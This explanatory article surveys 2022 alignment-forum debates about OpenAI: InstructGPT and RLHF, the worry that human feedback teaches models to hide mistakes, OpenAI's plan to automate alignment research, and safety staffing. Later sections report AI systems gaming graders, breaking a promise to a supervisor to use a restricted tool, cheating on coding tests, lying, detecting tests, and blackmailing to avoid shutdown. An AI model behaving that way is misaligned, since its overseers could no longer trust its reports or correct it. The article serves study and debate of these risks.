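# The alignment community's forum debates about OpenAI in 2022

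## The forums, OpenAI and the dispute over the InstructGPT experiment

In 2022 people who worried about the risks of advanced AI argued at length about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the language model GPT-3. Most of the argument took place on three connected web forums: LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. Participants disagreed about whether OpenAI's safety research made anyone safer, whether the research plan it published in August could work, whether people who feared AI should take jobs there and, from 30 November, what the release of ChatGPT had shown. Often the dispute was entirely about whether a given project was alignment research or capabilities research. Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend, while capabilities research mainly makes systems more able rather than safer.

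LessWrong began in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, built around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could kill everyone. Anyone can register and write there, under a real name or a pseudonym. The LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical work. Only members can post to it directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum is for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, so its users asked more often about jobs and donations. Current and former OpenAI staff wrote on these sites, as did researchers from other laboratories, students and amateurs.

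Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes of well-regarded users count for more. The total, called karma, helps determine what other readers see. In 2022 LessWrong added a separate vote for agreement, so readers could upvote a good comment while rejecting its conclusion. Neither number measures opinion in the field. People came to these forums because they already took the danger from AI seriously, and machine learning researchers who did not take it seriously mostly published elsewhere and never joined the threads.

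OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. By the beginning of 2022 it ran a commercial arm under the non-profit's board, had a billion dollars from Microsoft, and sold access to GPT-3 through an API. A group of its researchers had left about a year earlier and founded a rival, Anthropic. The remaining alignment team produced InstructGPT, a set of retrained versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI announced on 27 January 2022.

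### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next fragment of text on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. To make it follow instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers had first tried on simulated robots and Atari games. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

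The contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, many of which customers had typed into the API. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, and did so for about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36) and trained a second model on them, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model gives every answer a single number, $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the one the contractor ranked lower:

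$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two answers' rewards into a predicted probability that the first answer is preferred. That probability is 50% when the difference is 0 and about 88% when it is 2.

The last step needed no human labels. The model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to raise its score. Put in words, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that imitated the demonstrations. In symbols:

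$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the starting model is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences. A model optimized hard enough against the reward model will produce answers that score well but that no contractor would like. The standard InstructGPT was also trained on ordinary text prediction during this step, because its results on some public language tests fell otherwise.

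The main result was that contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, though it did no better on two tests of bias. OpenAI said the additional training used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3's original training.

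These results are solid, but they measure only what raters liked on the sort of prompts that customers sent. A second group of contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of its own raters. But raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues stated explicitly that they had aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with "human values" in general.

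### Whether InstructGPT was "more aligned"

The forum dispute was over what to call this, and it is clearest in a LessWrong exchange between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka. Christiano had helped to invent RLHF, led alignment work at OpenAI and co-written the InstructGPT paper, but by then he ran his own non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Habryka ran LessWrong. They wrote after the January announcement and before late August 2022, when Habryka linked to the thread. The exchange was most likely in the spring, because they refer to a new project at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

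Christiano began with the optimistic claim that companies, which had been deploying plainly unaligned models, were now moving to models that went wrong for two more tractable reasons: people make mistakes when they judge outputs, and good average behaviour is not enough in high-stakes settings. Habryka rejected the premise, writing that "Instruct-GPT is not more aligned than GPT-3." It was more capable at many tasks, Habryka wrote, but the field had made no progress at pointing a system towards human values. Worse, in Habryka's view, any company now had a cheap way to train away surface problems, so obvious failures would show up less often while their causes remained.

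Christiano then asked Habryka to define alignment. Christiano himself meant intent alignment, in which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. He argued that on many inputs GPT-3 was not trying to do that and InstructGPT was, "to the extent that it is trying to do anything at all". Habryka disagreed even under that definition. He said that nobody knew what InstructGPT was trying to do, and that most of its internal processing probably still served to produce text like its training data, with a few behaviors added by human feedback. If it really were trying to help, he argued, people should be able to get much more use out of it.

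Christiano and Habryka used the word "aligned" differently even after they had nominally agreed on a definition. Christiano treated alignment as a matter of degree that showed in a model's behaviour on typical inputs. Habryka used the word to describe the goal inside a system, and thought it applied only if that goal would hold up in far more powerful systems. In his sense, a model could be somewhat "more aligned" and remain mostly unaligned. Ouyang and colleagues used the word in a third way, calling a model aligned if it was helpful, truthful and harmless, as judged largely by raters.

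As the paper used the word, InstructGPT was more aligned on most of the measures, more or less by construction. The size comparison also gives Christiano's reading some support. It is hard to believe that a little extra training put more knowledge into a small model than GPT-3 had with a hundred times the parameters, so most of the gain presumably came from the small model using what it knew in the way users wanted. Habryka could accept all these results and reply that being useful on request is exactly what customers pay for. No preference test could settle the question about inner goals. Christiano conceded a version of this difficulty, asking whether InstructGPT, when it summarises a story, is trying to summarise it or trying to work out what the person wants and supply that, but doubted that the model was smart enough for the distinction to mean much yet. The two stopped there, agreeing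 that their assumptions were too far apart for a comment thread.

The debate was still confused in December, when Buck (2022) complained in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* that people arguing over whether RLHF was promising, hopeless or "just capabilities research" kept conflating separate questions.

### Whether human feedback teaches models to hide mistakes

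In August 2022, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a more damaging charge than mislabelling. Commenting on a post by an OpenAI employee, he argued that RLHF makes alignment harder because it selects for "any heuristic/strategy which, even by accident, hides bad behavior from humans". Raters reward what looks good to them, so training strengthens whatever makes a bad answer look good, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. In the standard example, from early RLHF work, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, and it learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

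The incentive depends on how often raters catch false answers. In an invented example, a model that cannot do a task scores 3 for admitting failure. A false answer scores 6 if the rater believes it and 0 if the rater catches it. If raters catch a share $p$ of false answers, a false answer scores $6(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 3 whenever $p$ is below one half. If raters catch 60% of false answers, the average falls to 2.4, so admitting failure scores higher.

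Raising the average catch rate may not be enough, because some false answers are harder to catch than others. If raters catch 60% overall but only 30% of the false answers that come with confident technical detail, those answers earn 4.2 on average, and training will favour them over an honest admission. The drift penalty slows this without reversing it. For the objective above, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the detailed falsehood began a tenth as likely as the admission, it ends up a third as likely with $\beta=1$ and slightly more likely with $\beta=0.5$.

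Zack Davis, a long-standing LessWrong writer, replied that RLHF addresses a real problem, which is that people are very bad at writing a reward by hand that captures what they want. Davis argued that if a reward learned from feedback is less wrong than a handwritten one, a developer can optimise it harder before disaster. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, similarly argued that human ratings are a better target than crude proxies such as making people smile, an old thought experiment in the field. Habryka was unimpressed by that comparison, since the ratings often came from contractors who thought about an answer for about a minute.

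Wentworth granted that Davis had a point, but answered that nobody can tell in advance how far a learned reward can be optimised before it fails. Wentworth added that a bad handwritten reward tends to fail visibly, which warns people, while RLHF removes the visible failures first. I think this is the stronger of the two points, because it only requires RLHF to be worse than handwritten rewards at warning people.

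Sam Marks, then a newcomer to the field, had already answered an earlier version of the charge. He argued that whether a model learns to deceive depends on facts nobody had measured, namely how hard deceiving the raters is compared with doing the task, how well people can check the work, and how the model generalises from its training. Early attempts at deception would probably be clumsy, so raters would catch them, and the model might then generalise towards honesty. Another participant objected that this holds only for models that do not reason about their overseers, since a model that does would learn to conceal its aims. By Marks's account, Wentworth and Christiano had narrowed their disagreement to Wentworth's claim that judging work is no easier than doing it and that better judging does not help until it is nearly perfect. The 30% loophole above is a small example of that claim. OpenAI's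 plan to build on RLHF, with AI systems helping people to judge, depends on the claim being false. People continued to make the original charge, and an EA Forum list, *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, includes the incentive to deceive among the method's faults.

### The mode-collapse post and its correction

The critics had mostly reasoned from theory until November, when they seemed to get an observation as well. On 8 November, a researcher known as janus posted Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), whose title originally included the words "due to RLHF". The post compared the original GPT-3, called davinci in the API, with text-davinci-002, a version that follows instructions.

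When asked "are bugs real?", davinci gave wildly varied continuations. The newer model kept replying that there is no one answer to the question, often assigning more than 99% probability to each successive word fragment. When janus edited the middle of a reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to nearly the same ending. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the newer model strongly favoured 97, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Turning up the randomness setting did not restore the variety. The replies stayed much the same for a while and then turned into nonsense. janus thought this looked like a side effect that no rater had asked for and that extended to material far from the training prompts.

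A LessWrong commenter offered a more ordinary explanation for part of it. If a model thinks a statement is 80% likely to be true, a helpful assistant should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five. This explains consistent answers to questions, but hardly explains a die that keeps landing on its highest number.

Another LessWrong user responded in a short post, calling InstructGPT a first success in outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training goal that describes what people want. The user cited the gains in truthfulness and the drop in made-up information, but conceded that RLHF did almost nothing for inner alignment, the problem of getting the trained model to pursue that goal. The user also conceded that success with a model less intelligent than people might not carry over to stronger ones.

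Several well-placed people then told janus that the premise of the mode-collapse post was wrong, because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus added a correction at the top of the post, removed RLHF from its title and repeated the correction in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had already disclosed, in a sidenote to its InstructGPT announcement, that the models in the API used the same feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI's later model documentation named the method FeedME, a form of supervised training in which the model imitates human demonstrations and those of its own outputs that raters scored highly. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus described discussing the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over months without anyone objecting.

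The observations still hold after the correction, but they describe a method other than RLHF. janus still held that RLHF can cause the same collapse, and cited an OpenAI summarising model that was over-optimised against its reward model and wrote almost every summary from one template, typos included. The drift penalty is meant to prevent this failure. A later comparison, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied output than untuned ones. The correction also weakens casual praise of RLHF, because anyone who judged it in mid-2022 by trying the instruction-following models in the API was using models trained another way. The figures in the InstructGPT paper are unaffected because they come from models that were trained with RLHF.

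### Newer evidence on models that please their grader

Christiano's puzzle about the story summary and Habryka's complaint that nobody knew what InstructGPT was trying to do both reflect the same difficulty. A model whose goal is to do the task and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike as long as the scoring is correct. In July 2026 researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a way to distinguish the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

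They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards one habit and some other authority prefers the opposite. In one set the grader likes a compact way of building lists in code while users like explicit loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference between the copies:

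$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model shows habit $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other authority $D$ does not. The second is how often it shows $f$ when it believes the reverse. The model must believe that the two authorities disagree, because when the team taught a model only one authority's wishes, it tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same, and the team could not tell from the test which authority it was serving.

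The team applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the starkest results from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

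The method passed a reasonable check. The team trained models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each model favored the party it was trained to please. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat its tests had a grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

This is good evidence for the general mechanism behind Wentworth's worry, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim for what its judge rewards at the expense of what its developers want. It is weaker evidence about InstructGPT, whose reward came from a model of human preferences and whose training was far lighter than o3's. The 9% figure also fits Christiano's argument, since the late copy mostly kept its word when it thought honesty would be rewarded, and better evaluation is a way to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues are less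 reassured by it, since a model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop being honest once it concludes that nobody is grading.

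## OpenAI's August 2022 alignment plan and the arguments against it

On 24 August 2022 OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, a short plan for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, wrote it with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The plan starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so anyone who thought that human feedback taught models to hide their mistakes had reason to distrust the rest. Leike, Schulman and Wu did not think RLHF would be enough for AGI. They wanted to use it to train AI systems that help people judge other AI systems, and eventually to train AI systems that do alignment research.

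### From human feedback to automated research

RLHF works only where people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI thought people could mostly do this with the models of 2022, but expected later models to produce codebases and scientific papers with flaws that people would not find without help. Such models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear. The plan's main remedy is recursive reward modelling, in which developers train a model on a task that people can judge, use that model to help people judge a harder task, train the next model on those better judgements, and repeat.

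OpenAI had some early results on using models to help people evaluate answers. A person who has not read a book cannot easily judge a summary of it, but can check the summary against a model's summaries of the chapters. Another model wrote criticisms of its own answers on a summarising task, and people who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The gain persisted when OpenAI had people write summaries that were wrong but looked plausible. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many flaws the readers still missed, since going from four flaws to six is a 50% gain whether the text contains seven or thirty.

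The idea of automating alignment research came from Leike's March 2022 blog post. He called his goal an alignment MVP, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest product worth releasing. Leike argued that even if a complete solution to alignment might be beyond what people can work out, they need only a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things at once. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million. Under the August plan, human researchers would gradually move from producing alignment research to reviewing research done by AI systems.

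The plan depends on the premise that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help, because a million ideas are useful only if somebody can pick out the good ones. Leike had defended this premise in March by arguing that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with help, they will not adopt other people's good proposals either.

OpenAI listed five limitations of the plan. It gave too little weight to robustness (good behaviour on unusual inputs) and to interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Using AI to help with evaluation could amplify small biases in the assisting model. If AI progressed in jumps, the lessons of InstructGPT might not carry over. The hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with finding a good training signal. And the least capable model that could help with alignment research might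 already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it first.

The list did not mention inner alignment, and Chris Leong asked what the plan for it was under dkirmani's (2022) LessWrong repost, *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*. William_S, who worked at OpenAI, pointed to another of Leike's blog posts, but was not sure the approach there would work in the worst case and hoped for something more robust. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that OpenAI might not need to solve inner alignment at the start, and could solve it later with help from fairly narrow systems that nobody fully trusted. Leong thought this could be worth a shot "if we lack anything better".

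### Iteration and failures that stay hidden

OpenAI called its approach iterative and empirical. It planned to align the most capable systems available, see what went wrong, and improve. Within ten days of the plan's publication, John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* made the general case against relying on this approach. He argued that if people can see problems as they arise, they will probably fix them and survive. He concluded that AI kills everyone mostly in futures where iteration fails, and that alignment research should prepare for those futures.

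People usually expect the loop to break because of a sudden jump in capability or deceptive alignment. Wentworth thought more mundane causes would break it more reliably. A software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages gets software that fails silently, and Wentworth thought RLHF had the same effect on AI. In another of his examples, someone asks a future GPT to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly. The model doesn't mention that the generator can be turned into a bomb, because the person never asks. Leaded petrol made engines run better in every test, but its harm to people only became clear after decades of mass use.

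Richard Ngo had already told Wentworth that he would fail an "intellectual Turing test", meaning that Wentworth could not describe his opponents' view well enough for them to accept it as their own. Wentworth attempted the test in a comment. Chip makers, he wrote, began with features about a millimetre wide and gradually shrank them to ten nanometres, rather than tackling every ten-nanometre problem at the outset. They met a few new problems at each size and used each generation of chips to design the next. On this view, AI developers could raise capability in the same way. Ngo called this a pretty good account. Another participant thought it overstated how much the empiricists expected surprises, since people at OpenAI probably believed they could already name the main kinds of problem. But they doubted that anyone could solve a problem before having a system that displayed it.

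On the substance, Ngo replied that weaker systems would show precursors of many of the failures. That is a good answer to the concern about deception, since early attempts should be clumsy. It doesn't address the leaded petrol example well, because no short test would have shown a problem. The reply also depends on developers looking for the cause of any precursor they see, whereas Wentworth expected them to train the model until the symptom went away.

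In December another LessWrong commenter put the argument about deception in terms of probability. Good behaviour in a test changes the odds that a model is aligned as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{good})}=\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

Suppose that one model in ten is aligned and that aligned models always pass. If misaligned models pass a tenth of the time, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to about 53%. But if misaligned models can detect the test and infer that they must pass to be released, they will always pass too, and the chance stays at 10% however often the developers repeat the test. A second commenter guessed that OpenAI expected to avoid this problem because language models would do research at the level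 of a graduate student while they were still barely able to deceive anyone.

### Three capability thresholds

Whether the plan's timing works depends on the order in which AI systems reach three levels of capability. Let $A$ be the level at which they become useful for alignment research, $C$ the level at which they become useful for capabilities research, and $D$ the level at which a misaligned system is dangerous.

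| Order | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| $A$ before both $C$ and $D$ | Safe help arrives before AI speeds up capabilities research. The plan can succeed. |
| $C$, then $A$, then $D$ | Safe help arrives, but capabilities research has already sped up. Success depends on which kind of research gains more. |
| $C$, then $D$, then $A$ | AI hastens the arrival of dangerous systems before it can help with safety. The plan fails. |
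| $D$ before both $A$ and $C$ | Only systems that are dangerous if misaligned can help. The plan fails unless people have aligned them by other means. |

The last limitation in OpenAI's plan is that models may become dangerous before they can help with alignment research. Leike, Schulman and Wu hoped otherwise because a research assistant needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields and can work in text and code without free internet access, and because language models do not pursue goals of their own "out of the box". Leike had also written in March that the assistant need not reveal everything it knows, so long as it is sometimes helpful.

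Jeffrey Ladish disagreed in a March 2023 critique, a sequel to the 2022 debate. He argued that aligning a powerful system requires understanding human goals, frontier machine learning engineering, and how to handle a process that may be working against you. He said a system that could help with all of these would already be nearly an AGI, so little time would separate $A$ from $D$. Akash, a forum writer, had made a related point on 30 December 2022 about Leike's example of a safe assistant, a theorem prover. Akash agreed that a theorem prover is safe and useful, but argued that people still have to find the right research direction and turn it into a formal statement, and that a system that could do that part would not be clearly safe.

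Nobody could say where $D$ was. A commenter on the August repost demanded the technical reason why training InstructGPT had been safe. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, replied that the drawbacks of so much caution over a model at GPT-3's level would outweigh the benefits. Nanda added that this did not apply to more powerful systems.

The objection that a model able to help with alignment research might already be automating machine learning research in general caused more trouble, because Leike had largely conceded it. He wrote in March that most empirical alignment work resembles ordinary machine learning research, but argued that this automation would probably happen anyway. Ladish called that a strange response to people who feared that OpenAI's own tool would do the harm.

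A small calculation shows when Leike's answer works. Suppose that at the current pace four years would pass between $A$ and $D$, and that AI then multiplies the speed of alignment research by $a$ and of capabilities research by $c$. The alignment work that gets done before $D$, measured in years at the old pace, is

$$4\times\frac{a}{c}$$

If the field has four years to solve alignment and AI triples the speed of alignment research alone, the field gets 12 years' worth of work done. If AI also triples the speed of capabilities research, the field has only 16 months and gets four years' worth done, the same amount as without AI. Ladish cited Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, for the worry that some necessary steps can't be sped up, however much help is available.

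Leike's answer changes the comparison, because if other developers will quadruple the speed of capabilities research whatever OpenAI does, alignment researchers will get one year's worth of work done without AI and two if AI doubles their speed. OpenAI should then automate alignment research, provided that building the assistant does not itself raise $c$. In December Vojta Kovarik, another alignment researcher, similarly argued that OpenAI needed to estimate both speed-ups and how well it could keep its assistants from being used for capabilities research. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that if the only choice was whether to use existing assistants, alignment researchers should use them. But he would rather do nothing if making the assistants useful required advances that would leak into capabilities research.

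Akash doubted that a company would hold back from building larger models even if it could. If a model doubled the speed of alignment research, Akash argued, a well-meaning researcher could justify building a slightly larger one on safety grounds, because it might make the research ten times faster.

### Whether people can judge alignment research

All these calculations depend on AI producing good alignment research, or on people being able to tell when it doesn't. Ladish pointed out that experts could not agree on which existing alignment research was valuable. They had spent much of 2022 disagreeing over RLHF, even though they could see the results. Leike acknowledged the difficulty for conceptual work, where the best available measure of progress was whether other researchers thought there had been any. He concluded that the field should iterate on real systems, which Ladish thought replaced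 a hard question with an easier one.

Wentworth doubted that help from AI would make up for an evaluator's lack of knowledge. He imagined a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the process is a ritual that lets people see distant places. The lord knows no chemistry, so he could listen to the two debate all day without learning which is right.

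Leike's premise is most likely to hold for work whose steps a reader can check, such as a proof or an experiment that others can rerun. It is much less likely to hold for a claim that some training method will still work on systems far more intelligent than any that exist. Even good reviewers can end up accepting mostly unsound ideas if sound ones are rare. Suppose that one idea in a thousand is sound, and that reviewers accept 95% of sound ideas and only 1% of unsound ones. Out of a million ideas, they would accept 950 sound ones and 9,990 unsound ones, so about 91% of the accepted ideas would be unsound. Generating more ideas would not lower that share. Better reviewing would, but training the model to please its reviewers would raise it. This can happen without the model having bad intentions, which is why *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay that adopts Leike's term,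 begins its survey of possible failures with AI systems that are not working against people.

Wei Dai, who had written about philosophy on LessWrong for years, objected that some alignment questions are philosophical, such as what it means to help a user whose goals are confused, and that nobody knows how to tell good philosophy from persuasive philosophy. Leike agreed that he was less optimistic about these questions. He wrote that it was easy to imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that few people could refute, but much harder to imagine the same for claims about mathematics or data. Still, he expected that preventing the worst outcomes would require few new philosophical answers. Dai replied that even a few could be a big problem, and that he most feared a process that seemed to work while it misled everyone. He suggested training AI on every kind of reasoning in parallel, so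 that developers would notice early if philosophy lagged behind. Leike's concession limits his premise to the technical part of alignment research.

### The December challenge and the answers to it

In early December Rob Bensinger posted a challenge on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on alignment since long before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected OpenAI's approach, which Bensinger summed up as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but strongly praised OpenAI for publishing it, because writing a plan forces a project to state its main assumptions in one place, where people can criticize them. They asked Anthropic and Google's DeepMind to publish their plans too, though Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had one, even a secret one. Bensinger also asked readers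 to write down their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before seeing any from Yudkowsky and Soares, to test whether the field could do without them.

Some readers thought MIRI should have contacted the companies before posting. Bensinger answered that people would criticise AI companies less if they had to clear every post in advance. When asked for MIRI's own alignment plan, he said that it had none at the time, and that no research direction it knew of offered a "significant amount of hope". He noted that MIRI, unlike OpenAI, was not building more powerful AI.

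Leike thanked the critics and asked for more criticism. On 5 December he published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), telling LessWrong that he did not expect it to persuade most people there. He gave five reasons for his optimism. First, AI had developed in a favourable direction. A few years earlier, the likely route to AGI had been agents trained from scratch to win games, which would have known little about human values. Second, OpenAI's goal was modest. Third, evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including alignment research. Fourth, OpenAI could measure its progress and iterate. Fifth, language models would become smart enough to do useful alignment research. Leike also wrote that developers must always show that a new system is aligned, rather than assume it is because earlier systems were.

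Akash's critique of 30 December accepted a good deal of this, including the aim of building research assistants. It broke the plan into six steps:

- build the assistant
- use it mainly for alignment, and slow capabilities research when necessary
- evaluate what it proposes
- decide when it is safe to build a stronger one
- use the result to end the period of acute danger
- work out what future people want

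Akash judged that OpenAI had covered the first step adequately and the second inadequately, was unsure about the third, and found nothing on the others. This is a little harsh on a document about research, but the missing fourth step is still a serious gap. Kovarik suspected that the plan represented only the views of an alignment team with no say over what the rest of the company did. Another reader compared OpenAI to someone exploring a minefield that has popping balloons at one end and doomsday weapons at the other. The reader wrote that mapping the balloons is sensible as long as you have decided in advance where to stop.

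In a follow-up critique from January 2023, Søren Elverlin assessed the plan against the standard criteria that goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Elverlin also complained that OpenAI had promised to be open about how well its methods worked, yet outsiders had to guess about the launch of ChatGPT.

Six months later, in July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and gave it a four-year deadline. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's goal as building a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The plan rested on the same premise as before. Leike told 80,000 Hours that year that he still expected judging work to be easier than producing it in many fields, including alignment research.

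### What AI does for alignment research in 2026

Leike later moved to Anthropic, and his *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) described how far automation had come there. Anthropic's Claude models wrote almost all of the alignment team's research code, whereas a year earlier people had written most of it by hand. The models also ran standard experiments with little help and did most of the reading of other models' transcripts. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep these tools.

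So AI has passed $A$, at least for engineering. It seems to have passed $C$ at about the same time and with the same tools, as Leike had expected in 2022. He wrote that AI research was starting to automate itself and that this might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

His report also bears on the argument about iteration. In 2025, models that had gone through heavy reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied, and most of them would blackmail people in simulated scenarios to avoid being shut down. These were precursors of the kind Ngo had predicted, and developers saw them in time. Anthropic made training data aimed at the blackmail problem, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate fell to almost zero. Leike takes this as evidence that simple fixes work. But it is also what Wentworth said developers would do, and a rate near zero on a known test doesn't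 show whether the cause has gone or only the symptom. As further evidence, Leike reports that when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of being tested, the model became less suspicious and better behaved.

Evaluation remains the weak point. Leike reported little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success, although his team had worked on them for much of 2025. He counts alignment research as one of these tasks, but thinks that AI can do much of it anyway, because researchers have found ways to score parts of it. One such score is the performance gap recovered, for methods that train a strong model using a weaker supervisor:

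$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{score with weak supervision}-\text{supervisor's own score}}{\text{score with correct answers}-\text{supervisor's own score}}$$

A supervisor might score 60, and a strong model 80 when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75 when trained on the supervisor's answers instead, the method has recovered 75% of the gap. An AI can try thousands of methods and keep the best. But the formula needs correct answers, so researchers can compute it only for problems that somebody can already solve. They have to trust that the winning method also works where nobody can check. Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce. Evan Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

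A reader of Leike's essay raised a problem that the 2022 critics had mostly missed. Human scientists can correct one another because they make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes in small judgements throughout their work.

Leike saw research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, as a possible bottleneck. He thought developers could work around it by training models on examples of good taste, or by having models try many things and then repeatedly replicate the most interesting findings. Even if taste proved hard to automate, he expected automated engineering to let his team get far more done, because the team spent only a small fraction of its time on decisions that required taste. Most of these workarounds would help capabilities research equally well, so they give no reason to expect alignment research to benefit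 more.

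## Testimony on whether safety researchers should work at OpenAI

On 25 August 2022, the day after OpenAI's August plan appeared, OpenAI employee Jacob Hilton made the case for joining the company in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). The post included facts about staffing and attitudes inside the company that outsiders had few ways to check. Hilton disclosed that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft. He also thanked nine other people for feedback, including Jan Leike.

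Hilton called OpenAI "a great place to work to reduce existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. But he thought it should put more into alignment, and if he had to choose between speeding up and slowing down its capabilities work, he guessed he would slow it down.

### How many people worked on safety

Hilton estimated that the research staff, about half the company, consisted of roughly 100 people working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. The 30 included people who worked on InstructGPT, on models that criticise their own answers, and on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked up answers on the web. He did not count staff who worked on commercial products, such as those reducing bias in deployed models, as alignment staff.

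Oliver Habryka thought OpenAI actually had around 10 full-time safety workers, perhaps slightly fewer. He counted a person who split their time evenly between safety and capabilities as half a worker, but his estimate was lower mainly because he considered InstructGPT and WebGPT mostly capabilities projects and did not count the people working on them.

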